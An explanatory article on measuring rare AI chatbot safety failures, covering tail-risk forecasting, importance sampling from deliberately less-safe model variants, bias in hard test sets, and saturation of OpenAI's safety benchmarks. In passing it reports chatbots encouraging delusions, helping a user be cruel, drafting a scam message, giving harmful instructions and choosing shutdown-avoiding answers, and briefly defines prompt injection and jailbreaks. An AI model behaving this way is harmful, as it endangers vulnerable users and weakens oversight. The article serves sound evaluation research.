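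Medical researchers face a similar problem with rare diseases. If a disease strikes one person in 10,000 each year, researchers who follow 10,000 healthy people for a year can expect to see about one case. In a case-control study, they instead recruit, say, 500 people who already have the disease and 500 comparable people who don't, then compare their histories. If 300 of the patients smoked but only 200 of the others did, the odds of having smoked are 2.25 times as high among the patients. For a rare disease, this means smokers are about 2.25 times as likely as non-smokers to get it.

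The researchers can't calculate the absolute risk from the study alone, because they chose to make half of the participants people with the disease. They also need outside information, such as the number of new cases in a national register. The sizes of the 4.7% and 1.3% figures on the hard set likewise depend on how the testers chose the cases.

A hard set is less informative than a good case-control study, because even the ratio of two models' failure rates on it may not hold in the wider population of conversations. Medical researchers try to recruit patients and controls without regard to whether they smoked. But testers who collect conversations that earlier models failed are choosing them by model performance, which is what they want to compare. On the hard set, GPT-5.2 failed 3.6 times as often as GPT-5.4 on self-harm. In real use, the ratio was about 1.35. Failures were few, so the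 95% interval is wide, roughly 0.6 to 2.9, but it still excludes the hard set's ratio.

### Extrapolating from the worst test cases

A chatbot's replies are partly random, so the same conversation can get a safe reply once and an unsafe one the next time. An error rate of 4.7% could mean that 4.7% of the cases always fail and the rest never do, or that every case fails 4.7% of the time. Asking 20 times instead of once doesn't raise the chance of an unsafe reply if the same cases always fail, but it gives a 62% chance of at least one if every case fails 4.7% of the time.

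A developer can learn about failures that a test never produced by measuring each case's probability of failure instead of recording a single pass or fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to predict how a model would do on far more queries than they had tested. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

The researchers measure the failure probability of each query in a small test, take the ten highest and look at how quickly they rise. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that under fairly general conditions, a suitable transformation of the highest probabilities falls on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit this line to the ten points and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

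For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the 1% most likely to fail each have at least a 0.1% chance of failing, and the top 0.1% have at least a 1% chance. The base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are −3 and −2, so a tenfold increase in queries brings the logarithm a third of the way to zero. If this pattern continues, two more tenfold increases give −1.33 and −0.89, or probabilities of about 4.6% and 13%. The developer would then expect the worst of 100,000 queries to fail about one time in eight, compared with about one time in 100 for the worst query in the test.

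Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. Another model wrote the queries, which asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some of the misses were very large. A simpler method, which fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the transformed probabilities, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its predictions were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

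To save computing time, most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. The researchers also ran a smaller, more realistic test, in which they sampled at least 100 Claude 3.5 Haiku replies to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a key word. In this test, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

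In another experiment, which involved no hostile users, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions on topics such as avoiding shutdown, under many system prompts for ordinary jobs in sales or medicine. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. If a developer applies it to a hard test set, it predicts the worst result on a larger hard set, not in ordinary use. It also fails if users change their behaviour after release, for example by sharing a phrasing that works. The straight line must also continue beyond the data. If one conversation in 50,000 is in a language where the model's safety training barely works, a test of 1,000 will probably contain no such conversation. Jones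 and colleagues checked forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, well short of the billions that a popular chatbot handles.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Other methods estimate how often a model would fail in a given conversation, which a single reply cannot show. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test to five small models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 random replies to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

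Sampling 10,000 replies per request takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used importance weighting again, this time on replies instead of situations. They made a less safe version of each model by shifting its internal activations away from the pattern associated with refusal. They sampled replies from this version and weighted each harmful one by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the less safe version would. If the less safe version gives a harmful reply half the time and the original does so once in 10,000 times, the harmful replies have an average weight of 0.0002.

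Unlike the testers with a hand-picked set, the researchers can calculate these weights exactly, because a language model assigns a probability to every word it might write. Angell and colleagues report that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling to produce matching estimates. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

The evidence is weaker for rarer failures. The researchers checked their results against 10,000 ordinary samples and left out requests that produced no harmful reply in those samples. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 samples. Some published estimates are far below one in 10,000, including one of five in a trillion, and ordinary sampling on this scale can't verify them.

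The main statistical danger is that the unsafe version may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose the original model agrees that the user is a burden to others once in 10,000 replies and gives dangerous practical advice once in 100,000. The unsafe version gives the dangerous advice half the time but agrees that the user is a burden no more often than the original. A sample of 500 replies from the unsafe version will probably include the dangerous advice but not the other failure, and the estimate of the original's overall failure rate will be about 11 times too low. If the other failure appears once, the estimate will be about 18 times too high. The low estimate is more dangerous because most repeated runs would give a similar result.

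Long replies make the weights less stable. A reply's weight is the product of the ratios for all its words, so if each ratio is 1.05, a 200-word reply gets a weight of more than 17,000. Angell and colleagues kept the two models close by blending them and by switching back to the original after the opening words. Their method also needs a reliable grader and access to the model's internal workings, which outside researchers don't have for ChatGPT or Claude. They tested it only on models that don't reason before answering, and only on single questions, while many conversations about suicide or psychosis go on for much longer.

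An accurate estimate for one wording may also not hold for another. When Angell and colleagues had a different model, Grok-3, rephrase the requests without trying to make them more effective, the probability of a harmful reply sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. Testing a hard case with only one wording may therefore miss a failure that a user would encounter by phrasing the request slightly differently.

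### Earlier and newer estimators

Wu and Hilton (2024) had earlier applied importance weighting to language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They kept the model's output deterministic and estimated the probability that a random input would make a very small model choose a particular next word. They found the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running more than 4 billion random inputs. With about 65,000 runs, ordinary sampling was almost useless, while importance weighting gave the best estimates of the methods they compared.

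Wu and Hilton also point out that any method of searching for inputs that cause failures can be used to estimate how often failures occur, as long as the researchers can compute the probability ratios. They could compute them because they had defined their random inputs by a formula. No such formula exists for what people type into a chatbot, and their target, a single word, is much simpler than a reply that encourages a delusion. Importance weighting also fails if the search finds no failures. For that case, they tried fitting a curve to the model's internal scores and extending it, which worked less well but didn't require an example of a failure.

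The follow-up study *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare failure into a series of likelier steps. If one sample in ten advances at each step, the chance of completing six steps is one in a million, yet researchers never have to estimate a probability smaller than one in ten. The method requires a score that rises as the model gets closer to failing. According to the study, the two kinds of error have different consequences, since an underestimate can hide a real failure and an overestimate can send auditors to the wrong place.

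In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) make the rare output more common by changing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, rather than shifting its activations. Their method needs no initial examples of the failure, but it needs a signal that shows which changes bring the model closer to it. They tested it on more than 300 rare outputs from two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. For one group of outputs, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. GPT-2 estimates from 128 samples could still be wrong by a factor of about 16 for the rarest outputs. The method can also badly underestimate the probability of failure if the altered model concentrates on the failures that are easiest to find.

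In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, so they don't need a second one. As the model writes, they repeatedly shift computing effort to the unfinished replies that seem most likely to end in failure. This helps only if the early part of a reply gives some sign of whether it will fail.

All the methods that keep the conversation fixed give a better estimate of f(s), the chance of failure in a given situation, but they don't measure p(s), how often the situation arises. Angell and colleagues used relatively small, ready-made sets of prompts. For future work, they propose modelling the prompts that ordinary users write and estimating failure rates across those.

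## How choosing cases that models fail changes the score

A hard test set is hard because of how testers choose its cases. If they choose cases that one model failed, the set becomes harder for that model than for others, and the next model can look safer than it is.

### Where hard cases come from

The most direct source of hard cases is past failures in real conversations. Williams and colleagues describe OpenAI's hard sets as prompts from real use that had previously led a model to misbehave. These cases are realistic because users typed them, but a failure can be included only if someone noticed it.

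Experts can write scenarios that nobody has found in the logs. OpenAI worked with its network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, who have practised in 60 countries, on tests of how its models, including unreleased ones, behave in mental health contexts. A psychiatrist knows how a manic episode develops and can write one from the first sleepless night onwards, though an invented patient may be easier to recognise than a real one.

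Language models can also generate cases, far more cheaply. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, produces artificial multi-turn conversations to look for serious misbehaviour, such as deception or help with misuse. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) caution in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that hand-written and artificial prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests.

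Finally, developers can search large logs for unreported failures. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened and judge whether ChatGPT had contributed. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. In one, ChatGPT had helped a user with increasingly harsh ways to make a girl cry. The search found this conversation because the user was growing anxious about whether she would reply.

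Doubling the breach rate is useful, but the gain is modest. If one ordinary conversation in 1,000 contained a breach, the reasoning models would still have to go through about 500 conversations with a worsening mood to find one breach.

In *Meet LASER*, OpenAI describes a cheaper search method called Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively (LASER). It combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth using in an evaluation. A logistic classifier is a simple program that adds up weighted features of an item and turns the total into a probability. LASER's features come from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

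Judging by the name, the method is probably a common kind of loop in which a reasoning model grades a small batch of conversations and the developer trains the classifier on those grades. The classifier then scores the whole log with little compute, and the reasoning model grades the conversations with the highest scores. The developer uses those grades to improve the classifier for the next round.

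Suppose a log of a million conversations contains 100 that a tester would want, and the classifier ranks 80 of them in its top 10,000. The reasoning model then finds 80% of the useful cases while reading 1% of the log. The other 20 probably look unlike anything the reasoning model has graded before, so the loop is weakest at finding new kinds of failure.

### How OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks

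OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks when its models were scoring close to the maximum on its earlier tests. It built the new tests, which its later papers call Challenging Prompts, around cases that its existing models handled badly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the conversations are close to a worst case. They are typically very long, and the earlier turns contain bad replies from past models.

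Those earlier replies make the task harder. Suppose a user believes that his neighbours are putting thoughts into his head, and an older model has agreed with him three times. To write a good fourth reply, the new model must contradict what the chatbot has apparently been telling him. A model that would have gently questioned the belief at the start may still agree with it here. In live use, the earlier replies would mostly be the new model's own, so a model that starts well would seldom face this situation.

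The addendum describes the sets as "representative of challenging examples from production data", but that does not make them representative of all traffic. Similarly, a random sample of a hospital's intensive-care patients represents intensive care, but it would be a poor way to estimate how many people in the town need a ventilator.

A representative sample of the public WildChat collection looks different from a set of hard cases. Other researchers had built tests from small sets of difficult prompts in the collection, but Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 conversations at random. About two-thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Like the Production Benchmarks, the sample contains real conversations, but few of them would give a model much opportunity to fail.

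OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant that it runs these tests on the model alone, without ChatGPT's other safeguards. This is the right choice for finding weaknesses in the model, but it is another reason not to read a score as the risk to a user.

### The October 2025 scores

OpenAI's October 2025 update produced very large gains on sets of hard cases. The table shows the share of replies that OpenAI's automated graders judged to comply with the desired behaviour. OpenAI used more than 1,000 conversations in each area.

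| Area | GPT-5 of 15 August | Updated GPT-5 of 3 October | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (psychosis, mania and delusions) | 27% | 92% | About 90% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | About 60% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | About 95% |

Two of these areas, mental health and emotional reliance, are also new sets in the Production Benchmarks. OpenAI published their scores beside those of 11 existing sets, on subjects such as hate, extremism and sexual content. Scores on the new sets rose by 65 and 47 percentage points. Scores on the existing sets rose by about 5 points on average, with no increase above 12.5, and the extremism score fell slightly.

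The update itself could explain this pattern, since OpenAI had not aimed it at subjects such as extremism. Self-harm was one of the targets, yet scores on the two existing self-harm sets rose by only 6 and 8.5 points. However, OpenAI had been working on that problem for longer, and the August model already scored above 0.8 on both sets.

The choice of cases could also have contributed. OpenAI had just built the two new sets around cases where its existing models failed, and the August version was the default at the time. A new model may do better on such a set simply because it fails on different cases.

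### An equally safe model that looks nine times safer

To see how large this effect can be, suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts. The old model has a serious weakness on 1% of them, and it fails each of those with probability 0.8. It fails each of the others with probability 0.02. The developer runs the old model once on every prompt and keeps the ones it fails as the hard test set.

| Type of prompt | Number | Old model's chance of failure | Failed once and kept | Failures when run again |
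|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious weakness | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 64 |
| All others | 9,900 | 0.02 | 198 | About 4 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 278 | About 68 |

The old model failed all 278 kept prompts the first time. If the developer runs the unchanged model on them again, it fails only about 68, or 24%. It almost always handles most of these prompts well but happened to fail them during selection. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, where an extreme result that is partly due to luck tends to be followed by a less extreme one.

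Now the developer tests a new model that is exactly as safe and also has a serious weakness on 100 of the 10,000 prompts, but these are unrelated to the old model's 100. The hard set was chosen without regard to the new model's replies, so the new model's chance of failing a prompt in it is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 2.8%. It fails about eight of the 278 prompts. The developer sees failures drop from 24% to 2.8% and could report that the new model is almost nine times safer, although both models fail about 2.8% of the full 10,000.

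The assumption of completely unrelated weaknesses is extreme, because two models from one company often share much of their training and so probably share many weaknesses. If the old model were also weak on half of the prompts that the new one is weak on, the new model would fail about 13.5% of the hard set and look 1.8 times safer than the old one. If both models were weak on exactly the same prompts, they would score equally on the second run.

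A stricter selection rule would not solve the problem. If the developer kept only prompts that the old model failed three times in a row, nearly all the accidental failures would be removed, leaving about 51 prompts. The old model fails 80% of these when run again, while the unrelated new model still fails 2.8%, so the new model now looks almost 29 times safer. Repeated runs identify the old model's real weaknesses more accurately, but they also make the test less fair for comparing it with any other model.

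The developer can prevent the error by running both models on a fresh random sample, where each would fail 2.8% of prompts, but when failures are rare this requires an enormous amount of grading. It can also choose cases using several models, including the new one. If it kept every prompt that either model failed on a first run, the set would have about 550 prompts, and each model would fail about 13% of them on a second run. The cases would still be hard, and equally hard for both models.

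The developer can also set aside a group of cases before running either model. For example, clinicians could pick 500 dangerous conversations by reading only what the users wrote. This set would contain fewer failures, but the clinicians could not have accidentally favoured one model when choosing it.

### What would show whether this affected OpenAI's gains

Some evidence points to a real improvement in OpenAI's models. OpenAI's separate estimates for live use also improved, and clinicians found fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that the choice of cases explains the gains.

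Luck in the selection probably played only a small part. When OpenAI retrospectively ran the August model on the new sets, the model failed about 73% of the mental health cases. In the worked example, the old model failed only 24% of the time when rerun on prompts it had failed once. If OpenAI chose its cases by the August model's failures, most of those failures were repeatable, though they could still be peculiar to that model.

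To measure that second effect, outsiders would need to know which models' replies OpenAI used to choose the cases and how many conversations it considered. They would also need both versions' scores on mental health conversations chosen without seeing either version's replies.

Scores for unrelated models on the same cases would be especially useful. If several other companies' models passed around 90% without comparable work on mental health, the cases were probably hard mainly for the August version. If those models passed around 30%, the cases were hard in general and the October score was a substantial achievement.

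OpenAI launched the next release, GPT-5.1 Instant, in November 2025. It beat the August model on every Production Benchmark in OpenAI's comparison but did slightly worse than the October model on mental health and emotional reliance. Either a real and mostly lasting improvement or a test that was unusually hard for the August model could have produced this result.

### Research on tests aimed at one model

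Researchers studied this problem before chatbots were in wide use. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) made four ordinary language tests harder by removing the easy questions. Two of the tests involved judging whether one sentence followed from another, and two had multiple-choice questions that needed common sense.

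The researchers adapted an existing algorithm called AFLite, which uses one language model, the adversary, to identify easy questions. The adversary turns each question into a list of numbers, and the algorithm trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data. If most of the classifiers can answer a question correctly from those numbers, the algorithm removes it. It repeats this until few questions are easy enough to remove. The researchers did this with 18 different adversaries and gave every resulting test to all 18 models.

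Filtering the questions with stronger adversaries made the tests harder for almost every model. On MNLI, one of the two sentence tests, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set of questions. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

But the ranking of the models depended on which adversary had done the filtering, partly because scores on the hardest sets were so close that a few questions could reorder the models. Another reason is that filtering lowered the adversary's own score the most. Models usually fell several places on the set they had helped to filter, and none rose.

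Tests that people had written to defeat a particular model showed similar signs. The paid writers of ANLI, another sentence test, earned rewards for questions that a model got wrong. The target in the second and third rounds was a model called RoBERTa-Large. Most other models later scored about as well as guessing on those rounds, while RoBERTa-Large scored markedly worse. Phang and colleagues drew no strong conclusion from this because their human-written tests involved only two of the adversary models they were studying.

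Filtering also favoured questions on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each question in the sentence tests, and the stronger the adversary, the less they agreed about the questions that remained. Some of those questions may have been difficult, but others may have been ambiguous or mislabelled. The same could happen in a test on mental health, because a search for failures will also collect conversations in which the grader wrongly failed an acceptable reply.

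The researchers suggested combining several different adversaries, which might reduce the unfairness to any one of them but wouldn't remove the disputed questions. They also advised against using the adversary's own score to measure how hard a test is. If the failures of OpenAI's August model guided the selection of the mental health set, then by that advice the model's 27% score is a poor measure of the set's difficulty.

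The study's models were small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and they chose between fixed answers instead of writing replies. The study shows that choosing cases that models fail can distort a comparison, but not by how much for a modern chatbot.

Newer evidence on chatbots is less direct. Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the rate of a type of disallowed content in real use differed between two OpenAI models by a factor of at least 1.5. Scores on the Challenging Prompts changed in the same direction as the real rate in seven of the 13, about what chance would produce. Choosing prompts that older models failed may be part of the reason, but the study did not separate this from other causes, such as changes in what users asked.

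A comparison by Sheahan and Carroll offers more encouraging evidence that tests made of unusual cases can rank models much as ordinary conversations do. They had a grader look for any misbehaviour in models' replies to ordinary WildChat prompts, then compared the resulting ranking of models with published results from Petri, whose conversations target serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both, and the two methods put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

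The researchers aren't sure why the rankings agreed. Petri's overall scores may depend largely on common faults, such as invented facts. If so, the agreement is weak evidence about rare and severe failures. The agreement also doesn't test the problem that Phang and colleagues found, because neither ranking relied on a fixed set of one model's past failures.

### Why developers select anyway

Choosing cases that models are likely to fail lets graders find many more failures in the same time. The August model failed more than 700 of the cases in OpenAI's mental health set. At the failure rates typical of real use, a developer would have to grade millions of random replies to find that many failures.

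Developers can also learn what to fix by reading individual failures, which they can't do from an overall failure rate such as 0.005%. An engineer who reads a few hundred failures may notice that the model handles a plain statement of suicidal intent well but misses the same intent when the user presents it as a question about a friend. Clinicians working with OpenAI wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts, which gave the company examples of what the model should have written.

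Choosing cases also lets developers test severe situations that a random sample would probably miss. OpenAI had already found long conversations particularly hard for its models, so it assembled a set of them from real scenarios that were more likely than usual to make the models fail. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in these conversations.

The blogger thezvi, commenting on the GPT-5.5 system card in *GPT 5.5*, approved of OpenAI's decision to build its categories around the hardest cases.

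### What selection costs

When a developer rebuilds a hard set from its latest model's failures, that model scores unfairly low and its successor looks better by comparison. Keeping the old cases makes the comparison between newer models fairer, because none of them supplied the failures. In its GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI compares four successive Instant models on the Production Benchmarks. Their scores for violent illicit behaviour were 0.921, 0.959, 0.925 and 0.934, with no steady improvement. But old cases become less useful as models learn to handle them and users find new ways to use the chatbot.

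Choosing cases that models have failed also misses failures that nobody has noticed. Past failures enter a test only if a user, an employee or a grader recognised them, and a search of the logs finds only conversations that show the signal it looks for. Sheahan's search began with users whose mood got worse. A person in a manic episode whose chatbot praises his plan to sell his house may become happier with every reply, so that search would probably miss the conversation. Users gave risky Claude conversations above-average ratings, which suggests that this gap exists in practice.

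Sheahan gives an example of how much a search can depend on luck. ChatGPT had written a message asking someone for a gift card, a common request in romance scams. The search found the conversation only because the user had mentioned being distressed in the message itself. It might have missed a similar scam in which the user didn't mention distress.

The last drawback is that developers may train a model towards the test. OpenAI uses the same taxonomies to teach its models how to respond and to track their performance. This is sensible if the taxonomies describe good replies, but it becomes a problem if the model learns the particular cases instead of how to reply well. After training on conversations about the delusion that neighbours transmit thoughts, a model might respond to that delusion perfectly and still encourage a user who believes that the chatbot is in love with her.

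A developer can check for training towards the test by keeping some hard cases away from everyone who trains the model. If the model scores 95% on the cases its trainers have seen and 75% on comparable ones they haven't, much of its apparent progress won't carry over to new conversations. The hidden cases have to come from a source other than the old model's failures. Cases taken from those failures would reveal training towards the test, but they would still make the new model look better than it is.

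## Why the tests are kept too hard to pass perfectly

As developers fix the failures that a set of hard cases reveals, newer models score higher, until nearly every model passes nearly every case. The test is then saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to show which models are better.

### How a test stops telling models apart

Suppose one model fails five cases on a 1,000-case test and another fails two, for scores of 99.5% and 99.8%. If the models were equally good, each failure would be equally likely to come from either, and the seven failures would split at least this unevenly about 45% of the time. Grading errors add to the uncertainty. A grader that wrongly fails one good reply in 200 would add about five failures to each model's count, which is more than the difference between them.

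If the models scored 80% and 90% on the same test, they would fail 200 and 100 cases. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million comparisons, and the same careless grader would change each score by less than half a percentage point.

A saturated test also hides later progress. Suppose the successor to the model with five failures has none. Two equally good models would produce a split of five to none about 6% of the time, which is above the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, so the test can't establish that the new model is better. It can still show that a model has become worse, since a drop from 99.5% to 95% would mean 50 failures instead of five, so developers may keep running old tests to detect such declines. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI checked that it resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety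 training) from earlier rounds of testing.

Scores can also level off well below 100%. OpenAI believes that HealthBench, its test of answers to health questions, is approaching a "noise ceiling", above which differences in score mean little. GPT-5 scored 57.7 out of 100 on it, and Astra, released 13 months later, scored 58.3. On HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on clinicians' work, they scored 46.2 and 64.7. Judged by the older test alone, the answers would seem to have barely improved.

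### OpenAI's successive tests

OpenAI's older safety test, the Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation, checked whether models would comply with requests for material such as hateful text or criminal advice. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* also describes a harder test, which used the 200 WildChat conversations in each category whose last user message scored highest on an automatic moderation tool. This selects the most offensive messages, which may be the easiest for a model to recognise and refuse.

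By July 2025, models had little room left to improve on the standard test. That month OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks online, and reported that it scored 1.000 in six of eight categories and 0.996 and 0.988 in the other two, both about personal data. An earlier model, o3, performed at the same level. The Production Benchmarks, which OpenAI introduced at the same time, showed a difference between the two models. On non-violent hate, ChatGPT agent scored 0.926 and o3 scored 0.840, so the newer model failed less than half as often.

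A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) stated that the standard test was no longer useful for detecting small changes and that the company would soon stop publishing the results. In the harder conversations, GPT-5's main model did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for illicit help but significantly worse on threatening hate and exploitative sexual content. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual replies and judged the violations to be of low severity.

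The sets on mental health and emotional reliance followed in October 2025. In November, OpenAI published scores for five models. The scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.944 on mental health, while all five were above 0.92 on extremism.

OpenAI then moved from saved conversations, where the earlier turns are fixed and the model writes only the last reply, to simulated users. A program plays the user and responds to whatever the model has just written, so a small mistake early on can lead to a worse one later. OpenAI designs these simulated users to be realistic but adversarial, and says they have been particularly useful in areas where its earlier tests had saturated.

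The scores that OpenAI published in July 2026 allow a comparison of the two formats.

| Model | Self-harm, saved conversations | Self-harm, simulated users | Mental health, simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.917 | 0.868 | 0.820 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.945 | 0.856 | 0.991 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.985 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.954 | 0.905 | 0.989 |

The three GPT-5.6 models score within 1.7 points of each other on saved conversations about self-harm. With simulated users, the range is 9.1 points, and Sol, the most capable model, does worst. The simulated test on mental health barely separates the three, so it may already need replacing. By May, it also barely separated the faster Instant models, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported scores of 1.000 for two of them and 0.999 for a third.

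The simulated scores count messages rather than conversations. Sol's 0.856 on self-harm means about one reply in seven broke OpenAI's policy. If failures were independent and each conversation had ten replies, about 79% of conversations would contain at least one failure. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true share would be lower, but still above one in seven.

Simulations also make comparisons between models noisier. Two models' conversations diverge after the first reply, so the developer can no longer compare their replies to the same message, and one model may by chance face a harder situation than the other.

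OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for its August updates, introduced six tests of how models treat users under 18. Scores on some of them left plenty of room for improvement. On the eating disorders test, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.635 and the new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.808. Scores on the self-harm test for teenagers were near the maximum from the start, between 0.958 and 0.987.

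Astra's September card continues the Production Benchmarks with a new measure, the safe completion rate, which covers a model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI reports that Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety tests, including those with simulated users.

According to the same card, OpenAI dropped two other tests for Astra because recent models had saturated them. Both measured resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email. On the first, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.649, GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.971, GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.998 and GPT-5.5 1.000. On the second, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.697 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.910. OpenAI had introduced replacements in July, and by September Astra scored 99.79% on one and 99.99% on another, which OpenAI already describes as saturated.

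### GPT-5.5 on the hard cases

OpenAI published GPT-5.5's hard-case scores in nine categories, alongside those of the Thinking versions of three earlier models. The last column shows the scores OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 in July, when it released GPT-5.6.

| Subject of the cases | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 in April | GPT-5.5 in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.940 |
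| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.990 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.987 |
| Harassment | 0.706 | 0.810 | 0.790 | 0.822 | Merged with hate |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Hate | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 0.868 | 1.000 |
| Self-harm | 0.926 | 0.961 | 0.987 | 0.959 | 0.917 |
| Violence (renamed gore) | 0.800 | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.846 | 0.800 |
| Sexual | 0.933 | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.925 | 0.944 |
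| Sexual content involving minors | 0.916 | 0.948 | 0.966 | 0.941 | 0.938 |

The categories vary widely in difficulty. All four models scored at least 0.990 on non-violent illicit behaviour, so that part of the hard set was close to saturation. Harassment still had room for progress. Its failure rate fell from 29.4% for GPT-5.1 to 17.8% for GPT-5.5, but most of the gain came with GPT-5.2.

In April, GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 in six of the nine categories. OpenAI wrote that "for most categories, regressions are not statistically significant." It didn't name the exceptions or publish the number of cases in each category, so readers can't tell which drops were statistically significant.

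The scores give a clue to the missing sizes, because each one must be a whole number of passes divided by the number of cases. Between April and August 2026, OpenAI published extremism scores of 0.906, 0.925, 0.943, 0.962 and 0.981. The smallest set that could produce all five has 53 cases. If that is the size, GPT-5.5 failed four cases when it dropped from a perfect score to 0.925.

Four failures are too few to establish a decline. In its May card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which considers only the cases where one model passed and the other failed. If two models were equally good, each such case would be like a coin toss, and all four would go against the same model one time in eight. The fall from GPT-5.4's perfect score would have been significant only if GPT-5.5 had failed at least six cases, for a score of about 0.887 or lower.

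By the same reasoning, the violence scores in both the April and July tables fit a set of 65 cases. GPT-5.5's improvement from 0.831 to 0.846 would then amount to one more passing reply.

The total rise in harassment scores, from 0.706 to 0.822, is more convincing because it would be statistically significant with more than about 100 cases, even without matching the models' results case by case. The last step, from 0.790 to 0.822, would need about 1,200 cases to be significant.

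Without this information, readers can't reliably judge from the size of a fall whether it is significant. In the May card, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 5.1 points below its predecessor on sexual content and 7.7 points below it on hate, but OpenAI marked only the smaller fall as significant. The hate set may be smaller, or each model may have failed some cases that the other passed.

OpenAI's August tests for teenagers have the same problem. The company reported no statistically significant differences between the new models and the GPT-5.5 versions. Yet a rise from 0.635 to 0.808 on eating disorders would be significant on any set of more than about 50 cases, so either the eating disorder set is very small or the company's statement doesn't apply to every category.

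### Risk that builds up over time

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. By May 2026, it was using tests that left much more room for improvement. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) covers requests that look harmless until the model considers what the user said earlier. For instance, a question about someone's working hours means something different after an hour of angry messages about that person.

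The warning signs may also be in a separate conversation, so OpenAI had trained a model to write safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern.

OpenAI tested these changes on conversations that imitate high-risk situations and reported how much ChatGPT's performance on safe responses had improved. It didn't publish the starting scores or explain whether a 50% improvement meant 1.5 times as many safe replies or a rise of 50 percentage points. But no model can give safe replies more than 100% of the time, so each reported gain limits how high ChatGPT's earlier score could have been.

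| Test | Reported gain | Highest possible starting rate if the gain is relative | Highest possible starting rate if the gain is in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% | 84% |
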